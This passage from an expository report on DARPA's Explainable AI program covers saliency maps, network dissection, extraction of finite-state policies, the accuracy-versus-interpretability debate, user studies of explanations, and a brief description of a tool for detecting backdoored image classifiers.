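| Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal values | 0.123 | 0.677 |
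| Sliding a blank square over the image | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE came out ahead, even of a method with access to the network's internals. On the pointing game, it won clearly with VGG16 but came slightly behind the best rival with ResNet50. The deletion and insertion tests probably favor RISE somewhat, because they measure almost the same thing that RISE averages, which is how the score changes as parts of the picture are hidden or revealed.

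### Labeling the units inside a network

RISE can show that a classifier depended on a patch of a photograph, but not what the network detected there. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tried to identify what individual units detect. Image networks usually apply each unit at many positions in the picture, so a unit's output is a coarse map of where it responds. The MIT group compared these maps with a large collection of images in which people had already outlined and named things.

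They called the collection Broden. It covers 584 kinds of object, 234 parts of objects, and a range of scenes, materials, textures and colors. For each unit, they ran all the images through the network and found the threshold that the unit's response exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarged the unit's map to the size of the labeled picture and kept the regions above the threshold. If M(x) is the region that the unit marks in image x, and L(x) is the region that people labeled with a concept such as "lamp", the match between them is the "intersection over union":

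IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The pixel counts are totals over the images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, people labeled 200 pixels as lamp, and 60 pixels are in both sets, then 240 pixels are in at least one set, and the unit's score for lamp is 60 / 240 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues gave each unit the concept with its highest score, and called the unit a detector if that score exceeded 0.04.

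That threshold is low. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, 100 pixels are labeled "lamp", and only 8 are in both groups. The unit scores 8 / 192, the shared pixels divided by all pixels marked or labeled, or just under 0.042. It counts as a lamp detector although 92% of what it marks is something else. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them, so the method is more reliable for comparing networks than for labeling individual units. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognize places, paid raters agreed with 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colors and textures, they agreed with 37% and 82%, respectively.

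Labeled units can explain a decision. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, describes a classifier that multiplies the activity of each of many units by a weight and adds up the results. The paper ranks the units by how much each contributed to the sum. For a photograph that the classifier labeled "gardening", the top units were detectors for a person, an arm, a plate and a potted plant. The same procedure can expose a mistake. The classifier labeled another gardening picture "cutting vegetables" because a unit for tables had responded to the ground.

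The method cannot find a concept that is missing from Broden, or one that several units represent together. Its labels can also become outdated if the network is retrained. When researchers retrained a network from recognizing objects to recognizing places, a unit that had responded to white dogs began to detect waterfalls. About 54% of the units in that layer kept their concept.

XAI paid for extending Network Dissection but probably not for inventing it. The original paper appeared in April 2017, a month before work under XAI began, and its acknowledgements don't mention the program. The longer version mentions the program and gives a contract number, as does *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). According to Gunning and Aha, Raytheon BBN's team, which included MIT, wanted to turn the activity of labeled units into sentences, for example one saying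 that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.

### Reducing a game player to a diagram

A picture explains a classifier better than it explains a game-playing program, whose moves may depend on what happened earlier. A recurrent network stores its memory as a long list of numbers. At each step it combines this memory with the current observation, updates it, and picks an action. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), Koul, Fern and Greydanus wanted to replace the list with a small set of distinct states that a person could draw.

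The kind of diagram they wanted is a Moore machine. It has a limited number of states, each with an action attached, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation. To get one out of a network, they squeezed its memory through a "quantized bottleneck":

b(x) = D( quantize( E(x) ) )

E, the encoder, compresses the list x into a shorter one. Quantizing rounds each number in the short list to −1, 0 or +1. D, the decoder, reconstructs the original list as well as it can. If the reconstruction is good, the short list of rounded numbers contains nearly everything the network needs. The full procedure goes like this:

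1. Train a recurrent network to play the game, and record its memory and observations as it plays.
2. Train one bottleneck on the recorded memories and another on the recorded observations.
3. Insert both into the network, so that every memory and observation has to pass through the rounding.
4. If the network now plays worse, train it further to match the original network's choices.
5. Let it play again, and list each distinct rounded memory as a state and each distinct rounded observation as a symbol.
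6. Use a standard algorithm to merge states that are logically equivalent.

With 64 rounded numbers, the memory could take 3⁶⁴ values, but the network visited far fewer. One machine for the Atari game Pong had 373 states before the merging and 3 afterwards, with 10 kinds of observation, and still played perfectly. Koul and colleagues first tried the method on small artificial problems where they knew the correct machine, and they recovered it exactly in most cases.

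The diagrams showed things that were hard to see by watching the games. In the Pong machine, each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the policy needed no memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation symbol, so the policy ignored the screen and repeated a fixed series of moves. In Freeway, the policy moved up at every step.

In four of the six games, the simplified player matched the original's score or came very close. In the other two, it scored much lower. In Breakout, the original network scored 773 and the best simplified version scored 423, partly because it failed to press the button that restarts play after the first screen. The bottleneck had learned to reproduce common situations but lost this rare, important one. An engineer who read the diagram as a description of the original player would have missed that the original restarts play.

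A small machine can also hide what the original one did. Four Oregon State researchers, including two from the earlier paper, found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) that the merging step had put game screens with quite different meanings into the same state. They went back to the large machines and simplified them more cautiously, for example by drawing a long fixed series of moves as one arrow. That left the "decision points", where the next state depends on what the player observes.

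The researchers then removed every branch but one at each decision point and ran the player again. In all seven Atari games they studied, the player kept its score without any decision points. One machine for Space Invaders went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. The policies could play a memorized series of moves and ignore the screen.

This includes Pong, where the earlier analysis had found a policy that ignored its memory and reacted only to the screen. Both descriptions can be accurate, because these versions of the games were deterministic, meaning that the same moves always produced the same screens. A rule based on the screen and a rule based on the number of steps so far therefore lead to the same play, and recordings of ordinary games cannot distinguish them. The two rules would lead to different play as soon as something unexpected happened. Danesh and colleagues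 concluded that people's intuitions about why a player depends on part of the screen can be highly misleading. On three control problems, such as balancing a pole, however, the decision points made sense and mattered to performance.

Alan Fern, who co-wrote both papers, led Oregon State's XAI team. The 2018 paper credits a DARPA contract by number but doesn't name XAI. The subject and dates fit the program, but the acknowledgement alone doesn't show which program funded the work.

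### Choosing examples that teach

Gunning and Aha list Bayesian Teaching as the Rutgers team's explanation interface. It is a mathematical version of how a teacher chooses examples. A teacher who wants a student to learn the difference between two breeds of terrier picks a few pictures that make it clear. The best pictures depend on what the student already believes.

The general rule, as *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes it, is that the probability of choosing an explanation x is proportional to the probability that x would lead the learner to the target conclusion Θ:

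P_T(x | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | x)

P_T describes the teacher and P_L is the teacher's model of the learner. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied the rule to ResNet50, the same classifier that Petsiuk and colleagues had explained. For them the target was the label y* that the classifier gave to an image d*, and the explanation was a set of training images {τ}:

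P_T({τ} | y*, d*) ∝ f_L(y* | d*, {τ})

Suppose the classifier has labeled a picture of a barn "flagpole", and a researcher has three sets of examples to choose from. She shows each set to a simulated learner, which gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.8 after the first set, 0.4 after the second and 0.2 after the third. She divides each number by their total, 1.4, to get the probability of choosing that set, which is about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 respectively. In the actual experiment, each set had four images, two of barns and two of flagpoles.

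Yang and colleagues also treated individual pixels as examples, and asked which pixels would lead the learner to the classifier's answer. This method is mathematically equivalent to RISE. So two of XAI's teams arrived at the same kind of map, one by experimenting on a classifier and the other by starting from a theory of how people learn.

The theory helps only if the simulated learner resembles a real one. Yang and colleagues built theirs from ResNet50 itself and replaced only the last layer, reasoning that ResNet50 matches human labels well. But this learner processes images in almost the same way as the classifier it is learning about, and a human analyst does not. They also tested the examples on people, who became somewhat better at predicting the classifier's answers.

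A more basic limit is that the formula favors examples that lead the learner to the right conclusion, whatever the learner's reason. A person could look at four pictures, decide that the classifier relies on the color of the sky, correctly predict that it will answer "flagpole", and still be wrong about how it works.

### Correcting a classifier with its own explanations

The methods described so far explain a model without changing its answers. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) used saliency maps to change them. The team included Petsiuk and Saenko, and the paper credits both XAI and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

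Bargal and colleagues worked on categories that are easy to confuse, such as similar species of bird. A classifier often ranks the correct answer for these among its top few choices but not first. On a set of 120 dog breeds, the classifier's first choice was right 86.9% of the time, and the correct breed was among its first five choices 98.9% of the time. The researchers reasoned that the evidence for each candidate could help to choose between them.

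The researchers started with training images that the classifier labeled correctly. In each image, they found the most salient spot, cut out a square patch around it, and saved the patch with the correct label. Then they blacked out that spot and, if the classifier still labeled the image correctly, repeated the process with the next most salient spot. For a bird, this might produce the head, then the tail, then a wing. They trained a second network to recognize the species from these patches alone.

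For a new photograph, they took the classifier's top three candidates and made a saliency map for each. If the candidates were a vireo and a chat, they cut out the patches that supported "vireo" and asked the second network how much these looked like the usual evidence for a vireo. They did the same for "chat". The final score for a candidate c was a weighted sum:

score(c) = 0.4 v(c) + 0.3 v₀(c) + 0.2 v₁(c) + 0.1 v₂(c)

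Here v(c) is the original classifier's probability, and the other terms are the second network's probabilities for the three patches. For example, the original classifier might give the vireo 0.5 and the chat 0.4. If the second network then gave each of the vireo's patches 0.2 and each of the chat's patches 0.7, the totals would be 0.32 and 0.58, and the answer would change from the vireo to the chat.

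| Test set | Original classifier | With top 3 candidates | With top 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 82.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| 120 dog breeds | 86.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| 100 aircraft variants | 87.5% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

For birds, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% removes about 15% of the mistakes. With three candidates, the method also raised the bird accuracy of a stronger classifier, which already combined several close-up views, from 86.5% to 87.6%.

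It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanations, because the new system also has an additional network that processes details at close range. Bargal and colleagues did not report a comparison with a second network trained on randomly chosen patches, which would have separated the benefit of zooming in on the evidence from the benefit of zooming in anywhere. The result does at least suggest that the saliency maps found useful parts of the picture.

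### Does explainability cost accuracy?

In 2019, Gunning and Aha still wrote of an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, the trade-off in Gunning's "notional" chart.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, attacked this assumption the same year in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reproduced DARPA's chart as an example of a belief without data behind it. She argued that for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and criminal record, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones once researchers have prepared the data properly. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model made of a few if-then rules about age, sex and previous offenses was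 about as accurate. She added that people who understand a model can find mistakes in it and in its data, so interpretability may improve accuracy.

Rudin also objected to explaining black boxes after the fact at all. An explanation that matched the original model in every case would be the original model, so a simpler one has to be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of the explanations are false. This objection applies much more to RISE and Network Dissection than to the interpretable models that XAI also funded.

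The XAI results don't support a simple trade-off between accuracy and readability either, since two networks with identical accuracy can differ greatly in how readable their units are. Bau and colleagues tested this most directly by mixing the 256 units in one layer with a random rotation, so that each new unit was a blend of all the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's answers stay the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

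In the same study, the deeper and generally more accurate networks had more concept detectors, the opposite of what one would expect from the chart. Networks with more object detectors also tended to be more accurate on a test of recognizing human actions. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks fell into two clusters, and those trained on human labels had both more object detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without them.

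Some results do look like a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Batch normalization, a technique that makes training faster, raised one network's accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply reduced its number of readable units. Making a layer three times wider produced many more readable units but lowered accuracy by half a point. The simplified players kept their full score in Pong but lost nearly half of it in Breakout. The trade-off seems to depend on the technique and the task, and these results don't imply that it always exists.

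Neither side's evidence covers the other's case very well. Rudin's strongest examples use tables of facts about people, while XAI worked mostly on images, video and games, where the inputs are pixels and simple rules about them don't work. Rudin and her colleagues did build image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts from the training data, and reported accuracy comparable to ordinary networks on bird species. Guided Zoom improved accuracy, but it is not a counterexample to the trade-off because it leaves the user with two opaque networks instead of one. XAI used "explainability" to mean whether people understood the system, and a count of concept detectors doesn't measure that.

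### Do saliency maps reflect the model at all?

A saliency map that highlights a bird may not explain the classifier's decision, even if it looks convincing, because an ordinary edge detector would also highlight the bird without using any information about the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked how to tell the two apart.

They proposed two tests of whether a map reflects what the network has learned. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and makes a new map each time. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. The second compares the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on images with shuffled labels, which could only memorize the answers.

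Some popular methods failed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which traces a network's output back to the pixels with a modified rule, produced nearly the same picture after the researchers randomized the later layers. Simpler gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people can't reliably judge by eye whether a map explains anything, because they tend to approve of maps that outline the object.

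RISE was not among the methods they tested. It seems unlikely to fail in the same way, because a RISE map uses only the model's outputs, averaged over masks. If a randomized network gave every masked photograph the same score, every pixel would have the same importance and the map would be blank. RISE shares a different weakness with other methods that alter the input. A photograph with random gray patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary pictures. Danesh and colleagues mention the same criticism of saliency maps for Atari-playing agents, where the altered screens may show situations that make no sense in the game.

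There is more reason to doubt that Guided Zoom's maps show why the classifier gave its answer. They come from contrastive Excitation Backprop, which also passes a signal back through the network with modified rules. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) examined a family of such methods, including ordinary Excitation Backprop, and found that nearly all of them produced explanations that did not depend on the later layers. The contrastive form subtracts evidence that would also support other classes, so the finding may not carry over fully. Guided Zoom's better accuracy shows that the patches were informative about birds, but not that the classifier based its original answer on them, since any good bird detector could have supplied such patches.

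Other researchers have questioned the sanity checks. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of task had confounded the results, and showed on simple tasks they designed that some of the failures could come from the images rather than the methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder and colleagues pointed out that maps close to noise can do very well on the test because noise changes every time. They also pointed out that when researchers randomize only the later layers, units that responded strongly in the earlier layers still tend to dominate the output, so even an accurate map should stay partly the same.

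These replies weaken the test as a way to rank methods, but they give no reason to trust a map that stays almost identical after the network has lost everything it learned. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

The dispute has since spread from pictures to explanations of individual units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) offers a single framework for judging them, with its own sanity checks. It defines a unit much more broadly than Network Dissection does, as any single number that a network computes from its input. This includes a weighted combination of neurons, or a feature that a second network has learned to separate out from a layer's activity. Researchers now label far more things inside a network than they did in 2017, and they still disagree about how to show that a label is right.

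## Did the explanations help people use AI systems?

Deletion tests and sanity checks compare an explanation with the model it describes, but they can't show whether it helps the person who reads it. DARPA needed experiments with users to learn that, and the results were mixed. People generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, and some explanations helped people describe a system or find its mistakes. There is much weaker evidence that explanations helped people make better decisions.

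### Five measures of an explanation

IHMC, the program's psychology team, hypothesized that the initial instructions given to the user and the system's explanations shape the user's mental model, which in turn affects performance and trust (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, *Metrics for Explainable AI*, 2018). Any of these steps can fail. For example, a user may understand the system and still do the task badly.

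Gunning and Aha list five measures that follow this chain. The examples in the table are for an analyst whose system labels video clips of trucks.

| Measure | What researchers want to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Does the explanation meet general criteria, such as clarity and precision? | An outside researcher goes through a checklist |
| Satisfaction | Does the user feel that they understand? | The analyst rates whether the explanation had enough detail |
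| Mental model | Does the user actually understand? | The analyst predicts how the system will label new clips |
| Task performance | Does the user do the job better? | The analyst reports more real loading activity and fewer false alarms |
| Appropriate trust | Does the user know when to rely on the system? | The analyst accepts its correct labels and rejects its wrong ones |

Gunning did not list goodness as a separate measure in 2016. His fifth measure was whether users could find and correct the system's errors.

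Researchers who did not build the system assess an explanation's goodness without considering any particular user, while users report their satisfaction after working with the system. An explanation can be clear and precise but still leave out what a user needs for the task.

Hoffman and colleagues tested their satisfaction questionnaire on explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. Experts wrote good versions, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. Eight volunteers gave the good versions an average score of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, about 1.5 standard deviations, but with so few raters it was only marginally significant (p < .08). Because the bad versions were obviously poor, the test doesn't show that users would give a low score to an explanation that is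 clear, detailed and false.

Mental models are harder to measure because researchers can't observe them directly. Researchers can ask users to predict what the system will do. Since a correct prediction can be a lucky guess, Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking users how confident they are and why they made that prediction. Researchers can also ask users to explain the system and count how many of the statements in an expert's explanation they include. In one example, an expert's explanation of cruise control contained six statements, including that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who mentioned three of the six would score 50% for completeness.

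These methods can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well but had a limited or incorrect understanding of it. They therefore recommend using more than one test. They also warn against assuming that someone who performs well understands the system, but suggest that researchers could use performance as a substitute for measuring understanding after confirming that the two are correlated.

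### Comparing versions of a system

Suppose that analysts tried the four versions of a system in XAI's template for experiments, and got these results:

| Version | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Conventional system | 74% |
| Explainable system, no explanations | 70% |
| Explainable system, partial explanations | 77% |
| Explainable system, full explanations | 73% |

Full explanations raise the score from 70% to 73%, but the analysts would have done slightly better with the conventional system, perhaps because the team gave up some accuracy to make its model explainable. Partial explanations work best, which suggests that something in the full ones distracts the analysts or takes too long to read. A team that compared only full explanations with none would have missed both problems.

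Researchers still compare different amounts of explanation in this way. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had each participant diagnose simulated spacecraft faults in two sessions, with a different level of explanation from an AI assistant in each. When the same people do both sessions, differences in skill between groups can't affect the result, but participants may do better in their second session because they have practiced.

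### DARPA's summary of the user studies

Matt Turek, who led XAI as Gunning had, summarized the user studies in a 2021 presentation. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, counted about 12,700 participants. Around 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900, in person or over video calls. He drew six conclusions:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
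- Explanations improve task performance only if the task is difficult enough for users to need them.
- Explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, and particularly valuable for unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting explanations can make users perform worse.
- Measurements can change over time.
- Letting users give a system advice increases their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

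Several of these conclusions imply that explanations help only in some situations. If analysts already recognize almost every loading truck, an explanation can't improve their results much, but reading it still takes time. An explanation may reveal a system's mistake, for example by showing that the system based its answer on the road instead of the trucks. If measurements change over time, a one-hour experiment may not reliably predict how an analyst will use a system after six months.

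Turek gives no effect sizes and does not break down the participants by study, so the strength of the evidence for each conclusion is hard to judge. About 85% of the participants were unsupervised, and crowd workers may have little in common with trained intelligence analysts. He cites only a May 2019 evaluation report on Phase 1 for these results, so it is unclear how much of Phase 2 the summary covers. The individual studies provide more detail.

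### Oregon State's strategy games

Researchers at Oregon State wanted people to be able to decide when an AI agent should play a strategy game for them. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiments they ran to find out what kind of explanation would make this possible.

In the first study, 124 people watched an agent that controlled a tank and repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. One group got no explanations, another got saliency maps of the screen, a third got bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each choice, and the last got both. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing the agent's choice and any explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored their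 descriptions.

Only the group that saw both maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw no explanations. The bars helped people predict decisions more than the maps did, but every group's success varied greatly from one decision to the next. There was also no evidence that any group improved as it saw more decisions. If the explanations had taught people rules they could apply to new situations, their predictions would probably have improved, unless the later decisions were harder.

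The researchers wondered whether people found the agent hard to understand because it had no explicit model of the game. They built another agent for a game based on StarCraft II. This one predicted what would happen after each possible move and used a search tree of future moves to choose. They then compared two groups of 11 students. One group could explore the search tree, while the other saw only an agent's immediate options. The researchers counted comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations:

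| Type of comment | Immediate options only | Search tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation about what the explanation showed | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about how the agent reasons | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a flaw in the reasoning, or of a confusing explanation | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 students with the search tree made at least one such comment, compared with five of the other 11. This suggests they used the explanations more. But they also had more to look at, and the counts don't show how many of their comments were correct.

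Some participants still struggled to make use of the explanations because they had to work out a method for studying the agent as well. The researchers borrowed one from the US Army, which had developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s. In the version for AI, a facilitator explains the game and the agent's goal. For each decision, the user then:

1. predicts what should happen
2. watches what does happen
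3. uses the explanation to work out why
4. writes down what they have learned

At the end, the user draws more general lessons from all the decisions.

To test the method, the researchers asked experienced players with no background in AI to find flaws in an agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only one group followed the review procedure. That group submitted an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the other (p < .0001). Dodge and colleagues do not give the sample size in their summary.

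A user could make many reports by flagging everything the agent does, so the researchers checked the reports against 10 known flaws. They measured recall, the share of those flaws that a participant found, and precision, the share of the participant's reports that described real flaws. The group that used the review procedure did significantly better on both measures.

This is good evidence that the procedure helped people find mistakes, but not direct evidence that the explanations helped, because both groups had them. Testing that would have required a third group that followed the procedure without explanations. The researchers also couldn't tell which steps mattered most, although they thought it helped that users had to make a prediction instead of passively accepting what the agent did. Dodge and colleagues concluded that using an explanation is a learning activity, and that researchers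 should treat explanations more like lessons than products to deliver.

### Choosing a drone and working with an AI teammate

PARC's test was closer to the military tasks that DARPA had in mind. In *Explaining Autonomous Drones*, Stefik, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) simulated drones that deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. The user had to decide which of two imperfect AI-controlled drones was better for a mission. The risks depended on the terrain, the flight path and the mission's goals. The system, COGLE, then explained in words what was better about one drone's plan and why that drone could do it. It also marked dangerous obstacles on a map, in case the user had missed them.

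The explanations only slightly affected users' ability to choose the better drone. They also did not teach users to weigh all the factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

Timing may be part of the reason. Users saw each explanation after making their choice, so it could help only if it taught them something that applied to the next mission. An explanation that one drone had avoided a certain ridge, for example, might not be much use on a different map. Stefik and colleagues suggested showing users the explanation before they decide. This would probably make the task easier, but it would also change what the experiment measures, since users could make good choices by following the system's advice without learning to judge missions themselves.

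In Oregon State's tank experiment, people also saw each explanation after they had made a prediction, and there was no evidence that they improved over 14 decisions. Together, these results suggest that people don't easily learn how an AI system behaves from a series of explanations of single decisions.

Charles River Analytics had people work with an AI teammate in StarCraft II. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that people formed very wrong mental models of the AI and often kept them, but used the AI better after receiving explanations. The paper gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement, so its result is hard to compare with PARC's.

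Hoffman and colleagues describe what psychologists call "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to hold on to a simple but wrong understanding. For example, a player who believes that the AI always protects its base might see it leave the base undefended and decide that it was setting a trap. The explanation would then have to correct the player's belief, which is harder than supplying a missing fact.

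The Charles River researchers also found that many agents that performed well were brittle, so small changes could make them fail, and that these agents were hard to explain. This fits with Oregon State's finding that some Atari-playing agents could keep their scores by repeating a memorized series of moves. When an agent has no sensible strategy, the most useful thing an explanation interface could do is make that clear to the user.

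### X-rays, driving and tampered classifiers

Three other studies appear in Turek's slides without sample sizes or effect sizes. Each gives an encouraging result, but they measured quite different things.

Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on a classifier that checks medical images for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. The system explained each decision with example images that the researchers chose using Bayesian Teaching. Radiologists in the study predicted the classifier's answer more accurately than they identified the condition.

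This suggests that the radiologists understood the classifier as separate from their own medical judgment. A radiologist who knows that the classifier often misses small collapses can expect it to answer "no" even when the right answer is "yes". But the comparison doesn't show how much the examples contributed, which would require a group that made predictions without them. It also doesn't show that radiologists made better diagnoses with the classifier's help, because it tested their mental models rather than their task performance.

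Berkeley built a driving system that takes advice. Users give it rules in words, such as slowing down near a crosswalk, and it changes how it drives. Turek describes this as the reverse of explanation, because the person explains something to the machine. He reports that advice made the simulated car safer and increased users' trust significantly more than explanations did.

People understandably trust a system more if they can correct it. But the program's aim was appropriate trust, and more trust is good only to the extent that the system deserves it. If the car became safer, users may well have been right to trust it more. To find out, researchers would have to check whether users also got better at recognizing the situations in which it still drove badly.

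Carnegie Mellon's tool was for people who check AI systems, not for those who use them at work. An attacker can tamper with a classifier's training so that the classifier works normally until a pattern, called a trigger, appears in the image. For example, a classifier might recognize traffic signs correctly but label any sign with a small yellow square as "speed limit". The tool altered images until the classifier changed its answer. A person then looked at the altered images for a suspicious pattern, such as a patch of an unusual color, and added the pattern to other images to see whether it changed the classifier's answer to those too.

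As of September 2020, a person using the tool was better at detecting tampered classifiers than automated systems alone. The researchers also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a tampered classifier. Of the three studies, this is the clearest example of a person doing a job better with an XAI tool. But the slides compare a person using the tool with automated systems, not with a person working without it, so part of the advantage may have come from the person rather than the tool.

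### Why people can like explanations and still decide no better

Someone who prefers a system with explanations is giving an opinion about the experience of using it. The decisions they make with it depend on two other things: how often they accept the system's correct answers, and how often they reject its wrong ones. For a yes-or-no question, the user's accuracy is

A = p · r + (1 − p) · w,

where p is the share of the system's answers that are correct, r is the probability that the user accepts a correct answer, and w is the probability that the user rejects a wrong one. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

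| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the user accepts (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers that the user rejects (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| User's correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 76 |
| System's answers that the user accepts (of 100) | 72 | 88 |

In this example, explanations make the user accept 88 answers instead of 72, so trust has clearly increased. But the user accepts eight more right answers and eight more wrong ones, so the total number of correct decisions doesn't change. Accepting every answer would have given the user 80 correct decisions. Relying on a system when it is wrong is called overreliance, and researchers can easily miss it if they measure only satisfaction or overall trust.

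*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found a similar pattern in experiments outside the XAI program. The experiments used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not increase the benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

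This seems to conflict with Turek's conclusion that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Both can be true, because the effect depends on what the explanation shows. If a classifier labels a picture "boat" and its saliency map highlights only the water, the user has good reason to doubt the answer. If the map highlights a long gray shape that looks a bit like a boat, it makes a wrong answer more convincing. Explanations help people catch mistakes when the mistakes are visible in the explanation and the user knows enough to recognize them.

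Even so, users may not notice when an explanation has failed to help them. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Someone who reads a fluent explanation may feel they understand the system, rate the explanation highly, and stop asking questions. The researchers also say that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model, for instance by giving too much detail or making users embarrassed about how little they know. Oregon State's review procedure includes asking people to explain the system in their own words, which can reveal the problem.

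Users can also draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation that accurately describes the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the whole field, argues that popular tools such as LIME make it harder to tell correlation from causation, and that explanations can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome.

It may seem odd that a good model would use such a variable, but there can be a sensible reason. Suppose sensor A records an engine's temperature plus some electrical noise, and sensor B records only the noise. A model can subtract B from A to get the exact temperature:

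A − B = (temperature + noise) − noise = temperature.

Sensor B is essential to the model, so an accurate explanation would give it a lot of weight. But the mechanic can't learn anything about the temperature from B's readings alone. A mechanic who starts watching sensor B for signs of overheating after seeing the explanation has misunderstood the engine, despite correctly understanding which inputs the model uses.

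This matters for XAI because many of its tests asked users to predict what the AI would do. Good predictions show that users understand something about the system. To make better decisions, they also need to know when the system's answer is wrong and have a better answer of their own. A user who can't do the task without help may predict a mistake but be unable to correct it.

### The planned tests and what DARPA received

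DARPA carried out the planned evaluation in Phase 1. Phase 2 was supposed to produce a more useful comparison on common test problems. Gunning asked bidders to think of problems that could become an open international competition.

The published studies don't appear to follow such a plan, which had already loosened by 2019. Oregon State and Charles River both used StarCraft II, but Oregon State had users look for flaws in an agent's reasoning while Charles River had them play alongside an AI. PARC used drones, Rutgers used medical images, Berkeley used driving, and Carnegie Mellon used tampered classifiers. Turek's summary combines the participants of many studies and does not rank the teams or methods on a shared task. The evaluator may have run common tests without publishing them. If it ran none, DARPA finished the program without a comparison to show which kind of explanation works best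 for a given job.

The teams had good reasons to use different problems. A method that explains a classifier by showing training images can't easily explain a drone's flight plan, and a task that suits one method may put another at a disadvantage. But because the problems differed, it is impossible to tell whether PARC's small effect came from its explanations or from an unusually hard task.

IHMC also seems unlikely to have delivered the software that Gunning had wanted for predicting how well an explanation would work, since the 2019 schedule mentioned only a theoretical model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, by William Clancey, a member of the psychology team, describes the group's task as formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to AI researchers. The contributions to the program that Clancey lists on his website are papers, presentations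 and technical reports, with no software. The list covers only his own work, so a colleague could still have written a program.

Clancey's list includes a theory that he published with Hoffman and Mueller in 2020. The theory treats explanation as exploration, in which the user forms guesses about the system and revises them. He also lists practical advice from the team, including a 2019 literature review for the program, a 2021 technical report on how to test people and AI systems working together, and a 2023 article on the minimum rigor that such tests need.

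## How can a learned component be checked before it is used?

Explanations do not help when a vehicle has to react faster than a person can read them, so Assured Autonomy's design tools had to produce evidence about the learned component before anyone relied on it. Researchers at Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt worked on proofs that cover every input in a stated range. Berkeley's group built a tool that searches simulations for failures, although finding none does not prove that the system is safe.

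### Bounding every output

Reachability analysis is a common way to prove a property of a neural network. An engineer takes a set of inputs, such as every speed between 20 and 30 meters per second, and calculates a set that contains every output the network could produce from them. If that set contains no unsafe output, the network is safe for all those inputs, including the infinitely many that nobody tested.

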